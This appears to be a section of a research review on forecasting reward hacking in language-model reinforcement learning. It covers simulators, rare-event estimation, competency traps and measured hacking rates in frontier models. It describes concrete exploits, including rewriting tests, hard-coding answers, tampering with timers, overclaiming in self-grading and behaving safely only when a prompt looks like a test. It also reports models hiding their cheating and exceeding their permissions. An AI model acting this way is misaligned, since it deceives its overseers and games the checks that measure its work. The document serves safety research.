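Before a training run, a developer may want to know when the policy will start using a known loophole, whether the environment has a loophole that nobody has listed, and whether the policy will find it. Forecasts of when a known hack takes over have become fairly accurate in small experiments, because researchers can count how often the starting model uses the hack and watch it spread in runs that use less compute. They have nothing specific to count for an unlisted loophole, and the available statistics only put an upper limit on how common it can be.

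### Simulating the run

*SimHack* reports 325 runs in the two LeetCode environments described earlier, where a model can write its own test function or hard-code the example answers. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and covered 33 training recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the choice and order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

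The simulator contains no language model. For each training prompt it keeps three probabilities, which are the chances that a rollout is correct, a hack or neither. It works like this:

1. The researchers sample the starting model many times on every prompt to estimate the three probabilities.
2. The simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draws imaginary rollouts from their probabilities.
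3. It scores each rollout against the others on the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. It uses the scores to adjust the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run ends, and records when hacks reached half of all rollouts.
6. It simulates the run 100 times, which gives a range of onsets instead of a single one.

The adjustment in step 4 is the part that the simulator has to learn. Each prompt has two offsets, one for correct answers and one for hacks, and both start at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, an offset $\Delta$ changes by the rule

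$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta_t b_t$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts in the batch, and the researchers fit this dependence to a few real runs, called reference runs.

Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% neither. If rewards on other prompts raise its offset for hacks to 2 and its offset for correct answers to 0.5, the simulator multiplies the 1% by $e^{2}$ and the 20% by $e^{0.5}$, then rescales the three shares to add up to 100%. The prompt now has about 28% correct answers and 6% hacks, even if the policy has not tried that prompt since the start.

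The main test fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast onset for eight recipes on the larger one. The forecasts of median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and actual rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe. The ten reference runs took less computing time than three runs of the larger model.

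Those figures slightly overstate the simulator's accuracy. For one of the eight recipes, both the simulator and the five real runs had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts and such runs are assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%. The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at forecasting the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, which is closer to what a developer needs to know to stop in time.

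Still, the forecasts were good enough to help delay hacking. The researchers designed prompt orders for this purpose, picked four that did well in simulation, and trained the model on them. Hacking began 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy before it began was slightly higher.

The simulator can also identify the prompts whose hacks are most likely to spread to other prompts. In the environment with visible examples, many incorrect programs passed because the examples did not expose their errors. Hard-coded answers were much rarer at first but later took over. This fits Zhang's finding that varied errors give training no single trick to reinforce.

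All this requires reference runs that already contain the hack and a detector that recognises it. If a larger model found a trick too difficult for the smaller one, the simulator would have no data on how that trick spreads.

### When the starting rate is a good guide

In the *SimHack* runs, a starting model that hacked more often could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less often. With the same starting model, using more rollouts per prompt or ordering the prompts from easy to difficult could make onset earlier. Extra rollouts may have this effect partly because each step contains more attempts, with 1,024 per step at 64 rollouts per prompt, compared with 256 at 16.

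Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, which includes the starting rate, identified the first hack in every main run where one took off. This seems to conflict with *SimHack*, but they compared hacks within a run, with the same learning rate, prompts and number of rollouts, whereas *SimHack* compares whole recipes, in which any of these can differ. A high starting rate can put one hack ahead of the others without determining how quickly any of them will spread.

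Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows both patterns in a single model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The model earned a bonus, which the prompt didn't mention, whenever its text contained a particular word. In one experiment the task was always to write a story about an ancient forest, and only the bonus word changed between runs.

| Bonus word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
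| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Ranking the words by their starting rates gave exactly the right order. In another experiment, the bonus word was always "silver" and the task was to follow a set of writing rules. The word took 38 steps to reach half of the texts when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the main reward, 58 when it earned credit for each rule, and 77 when it earned credit for each rule on a shorter list. The word spread most slowly in the last case, where the model could keep improving at following the rules.

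Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be exploited, but its experiment didn't test very rare ones. Even "Tuesday" was about 14 times as common as all the empty answers combined from Lyu and colleagues' untouched policy. The starting rate of "Tuesday" is also uncertain. The three lowest percentages are consistent with counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories, and one occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115.

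### Estimating rates too low to count

Measuring the rate of a hack that occurs once in a million rollouts takes millions of rollouts if we simply count. EleutherAI, a research group, tried importance sampling, which needs less compute, on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. This method makes the rare event common, then corrects the estimate for that change.

The researchers trained a copy of the model on programs that exploited flawed tests, leaving out any reasoning. They then let the copy reason before answering, and took the opening words of its reasoning. Finally, they had the original model continue from each opening and checked whether the result was an exploit. If $p(y)$ is the probability that the original model would write opening $y$ by itself, $q(y)$ is the probability that the copy would, and $E$ is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $m$ attempts is

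$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Suppose the copy uses an opening 10% of the time and the original model uses it once in 100,000 attempts. If half of the continuations are exploits, that opening adds 1 in 200,000 to the estimated rate. Ordinary sampling would take about 200,000 attempts to produce one such exploit.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct counts at several points while the original model was itself learning to exploit tests.

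| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Counted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 91 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |

The first three estimates are too low by two to five orders of magnitude. The first count includes very few exploits, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold gap. In a run of 76,800 rollouts, the first estimate implies practically no chance of a hack, while the counted rate implies about 22 hacks. By checkpoint 76, the estimate was too high instead, giving a probability of 1.4, which is impossible.

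### Accidents that become deliberate

The early estimates failed because the method assumed that a model would reason about cheating before it cheated. The researchers searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such words in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to produce code that exploited the tests, and later ones began to look deliberate.

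These percentages are a rough guide to intention, because a word search can miss a plan that uses other words. But if early hacks are mostly accidents, the chance that a model will plan to cheat is the wrong thing for a developer to estimate at the start of training, because accidents can earn reward before any plan appears.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI measured how steeply the estimate for each type of exploit rose over the first few checkpoints, and used this to predict whether the model would eventually use that type in more than 10% of attempts. With two checkpoints, a type that passed 10% had a steeper rise than one that didn't about 90% of the time, and with three it always did. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that didn't pass 10% came from a control model that had never trained on exploits. Telling that model apart from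 one that had is much easier than predicting which of several similar runs will go wrong.

The original model also learned from examples of exploits through supervised fine-tuning, rather than by earning reward. This made the experiments cheaper and more predictable, and EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* had reported unexpected difficulty in getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. But the study therefore tested forecasts of how a model generalises from hacks it has been shown, not of whether it will discover one.

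There is some evidence of a similar progression under reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with exploitable tests. On one sorting problem, a model learned to return an object that counts as equal to anything. Its reasoning treated this as a proper solution at step 40 and included doubts at step 80. By step 140, the reasoning included a statement that the trick didn't sort the list but would pass the tests.

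Beigi and colleagues also asked checkpoints (saved copies of the model) whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and why. Scores based on the answers predicted later hacking, even for checkpoints that still rarely hacked. Like EleutherAI's trend, this method needs checkpoints from the run, so a developer can use it during training but not before.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

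A more successful way to estimate rare behaviour uses the fact that some prompts are much more likely to produce it than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how a released model would behave over far more queries than its developers could test. They measured the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test query, even if the model hadn't produced it, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries.

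If $Q(n)$ is the probability for the riskiest of about $n$ queries, their method assumes that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by the same proportion whenever $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. $-\ln Q(n)$ has then shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again at each tenfold step gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

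For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and only 34% were underestimates. The forecasts extended to sizes about three orders of magnitude larger than the test set.

A developer could use the same approach to find the training prompts most likely to trigger a known hack. It works best when the hack is a fixed string such as "{", because the developer can then compute the string's probability directly from the model instead of sampling repeatedly. If the hack can take many forms, measuring one form misses the rest. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the larger set of queries resembles the test set and is given to the same model. Training violates the second assumption because it changes the policy, so the policy that receives later prompts is different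 from the one the developer measured.

### What can be learned from finding nothing

Suppose a developer samples $n$ rollouts from the starting model and sees no hacks. If a hack has probability $p$ in each rollout, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial had.

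If a developer samples 10,000 rollouts before training and finds no hacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hack rate is about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, a training run of 76,800 rollouts would still contain about 23 hacks on average. To lower the limit to 0.05 expected hacks in the run, the developer would have to sample 4.6 million rollouts, 60 times as many as the run itself.

A much smaller sample can be enough if a hack needs hundreds of rewards to take off. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses before each run. A pattern missing from all of them probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,300 responses, or fewer than 0.19 responses per step. That limit is a tenth of the lowest exposure at which any pattern took off in their main runs, so the pattern could be ignored as long as its rate didn't rise during training.

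The rule also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages or sexes. For loopholes, $n$ includes only rollouts on tasks that have the flaw. If those make up 1% of the 10,000 rollouts, $n$ is 100, and a hack could still appear in 3% of attempts on those tasks.

The limit covers only hacks that the developer would have recognised. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for side effects when it reports that a drug had none. Similarly, a search for known phrases can't rule out a loophole that those phrases don't match. Checking every rewarded answer with a stricter scorer is better, because it catches wrong answers of any kind. But it would miss an agent that copied a leftover fix from a project's history, since the copied fix is correct.

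### Estimating the share of unseen methods

Even without a list, the methods that appear in a sample give some information about the ones that don't. The Good–Turing formula, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. The reasoning is that if you removed one observation at random, its kind would be missing from the rest of the sample only if it had appeared exactly once.

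*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image library, 447 paths through the code had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, or one in 142,000. No input had crashed the program, and any crash would have counted as a new kind of result, so 7 in a million was also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

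A developer could sort rollouts by the method they use and estimate the chance of a new method from the number that appeared only once. If 20 methods appeared once each in 10,000 rollouts, about 0.2% of further rollouts should use a method not yet seen. The estimate wouldn't distinguish a legitimate new method from a hack. It would also depend on how finely the developer sorted the rollouts, because if every difference in wording counted as a new method, almost every rollout would have a method of its own.

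### Why these limits weaken as the policy changes

Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that future rollouts come from the same policy as the sample, but training changes the policy. In the Manufactoria experiment, the starting model's 12,800 failures put its success rate below about 1 in 4,300, yet after training it succeeded almost every time. The limit was reasonable for the starting model but could not be used to predict the effect of training.

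Fuzzing has a milder version of this problem. Böhme's fuzzer kept inputs that reached new code and generated more inputs from them, so its search improved over time. Ten minutes into one test, a related extrapolation method predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In Böhme's tests, such errors were largest in the first hours and shrank as the inputs accumulated. A policy, however, may keep changing for the whole training run, because training is meant to change it.

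Repeating the sample at each checkpoint helps because it gives a new limit for the policy at that point. But a low Good–Turing estimate late in training may only mean that the policy has started to repeat itself. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a simplified system that generates candidates, keeps those that a checker accepts, and retrains on them. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an accepted candidate, relative to an undiscovered one, by a fixed factor. If the factor is $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, these odds grow 22,000-fold in 100 rounds. Few kinds of candidate then appear only once in a sample, so the estimate is low even if many kinds remain undiscovered.

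Pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution each round limits the advantage. Some training methods do something similar by penalising a policy for drifting too far. In the same example, a pull half as strong as the reinforcement would limit the advantage to about sevenfold. Without such a pull, a policy in a competency trap could make a flawed environment appear free of loopholes, and a developer might later find the loophole when reusing the environment with a different starting model.

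## Does a model's competence lead it towards reward hacks or away from them?

If a developer reuses a flawed environment with a stronger starting model, the stronger model might still not exploit a loophole that the weaker one never used. A model that solves most of its tasks honestly already earns most of the available reward, so a hack can't earn much more and GRPO reinforces it only weakly. On this prediction, the competency trap protects the developer from reward hacks.

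The opposite prediction is that the stronger model will exploit the loophole right away. A model that is good at working out where reward comes from will try the easiest source to reach first. If that source is a loophole, training can make the hack the model's usual method before it has tried anything else, and the competency trap then keeps the model using it.

The predictions can both be plausible because protection comes from skill at the intended task, while lock-in comes from skill at finding reward from any source. Better models tend to have more of both skills.

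### The nearest reward in a small world

The best evidence for lock-in comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these puzzles into text for language models. Training uses an observed reward, and in some puzzles a separate hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the available moves but doesn't explain the goal.

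In a puzzle called Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. But it can instead step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat, much as the CoastRunners boat circled the same three targets. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and all four settled on this two-cell loop. For the two larger models, observed reward rose to about +22 while hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about +50 for completing laps. According to the paper, the policies never sampled a lap-completing strategy.

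The loop doesn't earn more reward than honest racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, went round the course almost perfectly with no training on it, and its observed reward was 24. The reward would therefore have slightly favoured laps if the policy had discovered them. If three rollouts in a group of four looped for 22 and the fourth completed laps for 24, GRPO would give the fourth an advantage of 1.73. Real groups are noisier than this, but the policy couldn't learn from a rollout it never produced. This is a competency trap in which the neglected method is better by the designers' standards and earns at least as much reward.

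Absent Supervisor, another of the puzzles, is less like a trap. A short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, so the gap was about 15 points at both sizes. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gap to the policy never discovering the safe route. But when no supervisor is present, the longer safe route earns less observed reward, so training wouldn't have favored it even if the policy had found it.

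That probably explains why most of their remedies failed:

- Finer credit assignment, which compares actions taken from the same position in different rollouts, led to the same result.
- A prompt that told the model to value unexplored areas only delayed the shortcut. The model explored more at first, found the shortcut and then kept using it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two did not help it break the pattern.
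- A small entropy bonus changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

The paper reports the prompt and history tests only for Absent Supervisor, and the credit test for that puzzle and one other. The entropy bonus is the only one of the four remedies it reports for Boat Race, where more exploration might have helped.

The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller models in one puzzle, Island Navigation, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Each step costs a point and drowning ends the episode, so drowning early scored better than wandering. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, but its other runs did not. Drowning is a competency trap here rather than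 a reward hack, because the hidden and observed rewards are the same.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the lock-in to the models' initial competence, meaning their ability to read the grid and head for the nearest reward. The lock-in itself is well supported, though the 14-billion-parameter runs on Boat Race and Absent Supervisor stopped before they had fully converged. The explanation is less certain. Before training, the models' observed reward in Boat Race was between −24 and −36, so they weren't getting good results with any method. An agent that moved at random would also find a two-cell loop long before it completed a lap. The model that raced as intended was among the most capable tested, although GPT-5-mini, another capable model, fell into the loop and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating.

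### When a hack fails to catch on

EleutherAI's researchers had the opposite problem, because they wanted their models to hack and the models mostly didn't. They built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed checker, and a secure checker showed whether a solution was correct. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the hardest was to alter the inputs from which the checker would later calculate the right answers. The problem descriptions contained hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model could in principle work out the flaw.

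The researchers mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were already fairly good at programming. They varied the mix of exploits, the settings and whether the model got feedback on a first attempt. Unless they told the models to look for hacks, hacking grew very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure checkers grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs counted as hacks were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

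It isn't clear that competence caused this apparent protection. The number of exploits may also have mattered. If the 26 kinds were spread evenly over the problems, a trick that worked on one kind of checker would earn reward on only about 4% of them, whereas it would work on all of them if they shared the same flaw. The runs were also limited to what EleutherAI could afford, and slow growth might have sped up in longer runs.

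To find out whether the models lacked the skill to use exploits or the inclination, EleutherAI fine-tuned several of them on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of them. When not told, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%.

The two models were therefore about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS was much more likely to hack unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why Qwen3 was so slow to hack under reinforcement learning. That guess is reasonable, but the comparison comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers had not yet run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

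### Knowing the hack in advance

A model's tendency to hack can come from a small part of its earlier training. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives two program files. One holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and the other tests the answer. The model can rewrite either file, and it earns the reward if the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

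Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with no preparation. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at arithmetic even though the loophole was open the whole time.

They then fine-tuned the models that hadn't hacked on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a real solution. After fine-tuning, the models' hacking rates were close to zero, but during reinforcement learning several of them adopted the hack within 100 steps. Hacking rates peaked at 80–90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the time in the final evaluation.

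For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B on the same solutions without the cheating ones. After identical reinforcement learning, it almost never hacked and solved about 78% of problems honestly. Both versions had practised the same arithmetic, and the difference between them came from fewer than 200 examples. Competence at the honest task protected only the model that didn't know the hack. This makes sense because overwriting the test always earns the reward, whereas even the honest model failed about a fifth of the time.

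A small share of cheats doesn't affect every model. Llama 3.1-8B never adopted the hack, and Llama 3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time. But when Khalifa and colleagues used a smaller set of 2,000 solutions, 5% of them cheats, Llama 3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time. That set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the original set, so the share of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

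The preparation also influenced which hack a model used. The prepared Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test to accept anything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without preparation, never edited the test and instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

The apparent conflict between *Countdown-Code* and EleutherAI's experience with Qwen3 may come from the problems each used. Every problem in *Countdown-Code* has the same loophole, so a model can repeat one trick and earn reward each time. In EleutherAI's set, a model would have had to carry the habit of looking for flaws from one kind of problem to another, and EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are bad at this. Khalifa and colleagues found a hint of the same weakness when they tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed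 the visible tests, 17% of those by Qwen3-8B were hacks, compared with 38% and 41% for two Qwen2.5 models.

A second team found similar results in the same environment. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), 10% of the example solutions were hacks, and a model trained only on the flawed reward quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a learned reward for resembling the examples kept hacking very low and made the model almost as accurate as one trained on the true reward, presumably because the other 90% of the examples were honest.

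Developers therefore can't assume that a new loophole will be unfamiliar to their model. A language model's training data includes public discussions of cheating programs and may include another model's solutions. The model can also copy a hack from other agents.

### When honest work is hard

The experiments with hard and easy maths problems showed that whether competence protects a model from reward hacking also depends on the task's difficulty. In *Countdown-Code*, some models started hacking when their honest success stopped improving. But others gave up honest solutions they could already produce, so difficulty isn't the only reason for switching.

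With respect to reward hacking, a strong model on very hard tasks is in much the same position as a weak model on moderate ones. Developers usually give better models harder tasks, partly because GRPO gives no learning signal on tasks the model always solves. A model's share of honest successes may therefore stay about the same even as its ability grows, and the protection those successes give against reward hacking may never build up.

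Protection also assumes that the hack competes with honest work. A model playing the arithmetic game can solve the problem or overwrite the test, and it has little reason to do both. But some hacks can accompany a real attempt at the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trained language models in four "vulnerability games", several of which have this property:

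- In the self-grading game, the model answers a question and reports whether its answer is right, with only occasional audits.
- In the compliance game, harmful and harmless requests come in different writing styles, so a model can learn to behave safely only when the style suggests a test.
- In the summary game, the reward measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text.
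- In the tampering game, the model submits code in a file that also contains a score field, which it can edit.

Models often learned the exploit in these games. Sometimes their ordinary performance scores stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed a problem.

Suppose that in the self-grading game, a claim to be right earns 1 unless an audit shows that it is false, an admission of error earns 0, and audits cover one answer in ten. A model that is right 40% of the time earns an average of 0.40 by being honest and 0.94 by always claiming to be right. A model that is right 95% of the time earns 0.95 and 0.995 respectively. The more competent model gains only about a twelfth as much from overclaiming. But it still gains something, and overclaiming doesn't stop it from answering correctly, so a long enough training run could still teach it to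 overclaim.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the same study and adds detail about how the exploits arose. In the self-grading and compliance games, models came across the exploit by chance, and training then amplified it. In the summary game, the exploit earned reward from the start. IBM Research also reports that exploits became more frequent as models became more capable, and calls them broadly transferable skills. The study's abstract describes the transfer more narrowly, as "structured but limited".

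### Rates in frontier models

Before language models dominated this research, the standard reference on capability and reward hacking was *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. They gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated environments. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes this change came suddenly past a certain level of ability. This was an early warning that weaker agents' good behaviour may not carry over to stronger ones. But those agents had not been trained on text about programming, tests or cheating, so their thresholds are of little use in predicting when a language model will start to hack.

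In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published examples of these models hacking its tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's table of how often a model hacked under different instructions. The rate was high whatever the instructions were. The model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when it was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, and 70% when it was asked not to reward hack. All the percentages are multiples of five, which would fit about 20 attempts per prompt, so the differences may be due to chance.

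That task was not typical. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that when METR assessed OpenAI's o3 before its release, the model tried to hack in only 1–2% of its attempts across two large sets of tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) rightly describe METR's published cases in *EvalSafetyGap* as examples from particular tasks rather than estimates of how common hacking is.

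The rates from 2026 vary just as widely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for one of them. The figures for impossible coding problems come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report, and Rogero collects the other two.

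| Test | Model | How often it hacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's cybersecurity tests | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% |
| SWE-bench Pro, real bug repairs | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 63% of successful repairs |
| Early MirrorCode tasks, rebuilding programs without their source code | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% |

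These tests define hacking differently, so comparing models is fair only within the same test. The 63%, for example, refers to successful repairs in which an auditing model judged that the tested model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Still, Opus 4.6 appears twice with very different rates, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

Difficulty seems to be one reason for the variation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't hack standard tasks could start hacking harder versions.

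The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. Of the studies Rogero compares, one by the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that they generally do, but its exception was Claude models. *SpecBench* found that more capable models hack less. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way, whereas Claude Mythos Preview hacked impossible problems less than Opus 4.6 did.

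Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of capability. Companies also repair the environments that encouraged hacking and train newer models not to hack, so a fall in the hacking rate may be due to that work. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes deliberately training a Claude model that hacks, predicts the same.

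### Stumbled upon or reasoned out?

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that agents used to find hacks by trying things at random, whereas recent models often think about how people will evaluate them and cheat on purpose. If so, we may learn little about frontier models from experiments in which a policy finds a "{" by chance.

Some cases fit this description very well. In one METR task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It decided to copy the answer from METR's reference program, and labelled this a "cheating route" in its own code. It later tampered with the timer, which would have let it record any speed. Random variation would be very unlikely to produce these steps. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR as saying that agents often cheated on METR's hardest tasks "in flagrant and elaborate ways that we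 believe humans would not consider."

Models don't always reason about cheating before they cheat. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and didn't reliably admit it when asked. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale and 28% didn't. Thaman also notes that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving, so a rationale doesn't prove that the model planned to cheat.

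If hacks mostly came from reasoning, models should hack much more when they reason more. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one of the tests for a programming problem expects a wrong answer. All six models compared at low and high reasoning effort hacked more at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models hacked at least as much without reasoning as with it.

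Reinforcement learning for reasoning did make a large difference to how often models hacked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with later versions that had received this training, and the later versions hacked between 32% and 170% more often. The increase averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. The researchers don't know whether the training had rewarded similar hacks or had taught a general way of working that leads to them. Part of the increase came from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to hack.

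The claim therefore seems right about complicated hacks but too strong about simple ones. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) found that when a model needed reasoning to make use of a clue, its reasoning almost always showed that it was using one. A hack with several steps probably also needs reasoning, while a short one can be a habit. Habits can also begin as accidents, as the early exploits in EleutherAI's other experiment seem to have done. Published collections probably exaggerate how deliberate hacks are, because a model that writes "cheating route" in its code is more memorable than one that quietly hard-codes an answer.

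### What this does to an argument from limited exploration

A policy's low exploration is a good reason to expect that it won't find hacks it has to produce by chance, such as the empty answer "{", because it almost never samples them. This reason is weaker for a model that can ask itself how the scorer works, because that single question can lead to many different hacks.

Suppose an environment has 20 loopholes, and a policy would stumble on each one once in 100,000 rollouts. It would use one of them in about 1 rollout in 5,000. If the developer closed 19, the rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that the policy also thinks about the scorer in 1% of rollouts, and that a tenth of those rollouts end in a hack. Its hacking rate would be at least 1 in 1,000. Closing 19 loopholes might reduce that rate much less, because thinking about the scorer could still lead the policy to the remaining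 loophole.

Reward for one hack can also make others more likely. After training on *Countdown-Code*, where the usual hack was to overwrite the test, two Qwen2.5 models hacked HumanEval by hard-coding answers to the visible tests. Their hacking rates among solutions that passed those tests rose from 3% and 4% to the 38% and 41% given earlier. A forecast based on how often the starting models hard-coded answers would have been too low by a factor of ten.

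A policy can explore too few thoughts as well as too few actions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* draws a related distinction between exploring what to do and exploring why to do it. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model could find unfamiliar exploits but rarely did so without being asked, which suggests that limited exploration of thoughts can hold back hacking.

Reasoning can also lead a model away from a hack, even when the loophole is easy to see. In the sales setting, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

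Developers who rely on limited exploration should therefore test the starting model twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with an instruction to look for flaws in the scoring. If the hacking rate is low in both tests, the model probably can't find the loopholes yet. If it is low only with the ordinary prompt, the model can already exploit the loopholes but rarely looks for them unless instructed to.

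## Can many agents find strategies that one agent would miss?

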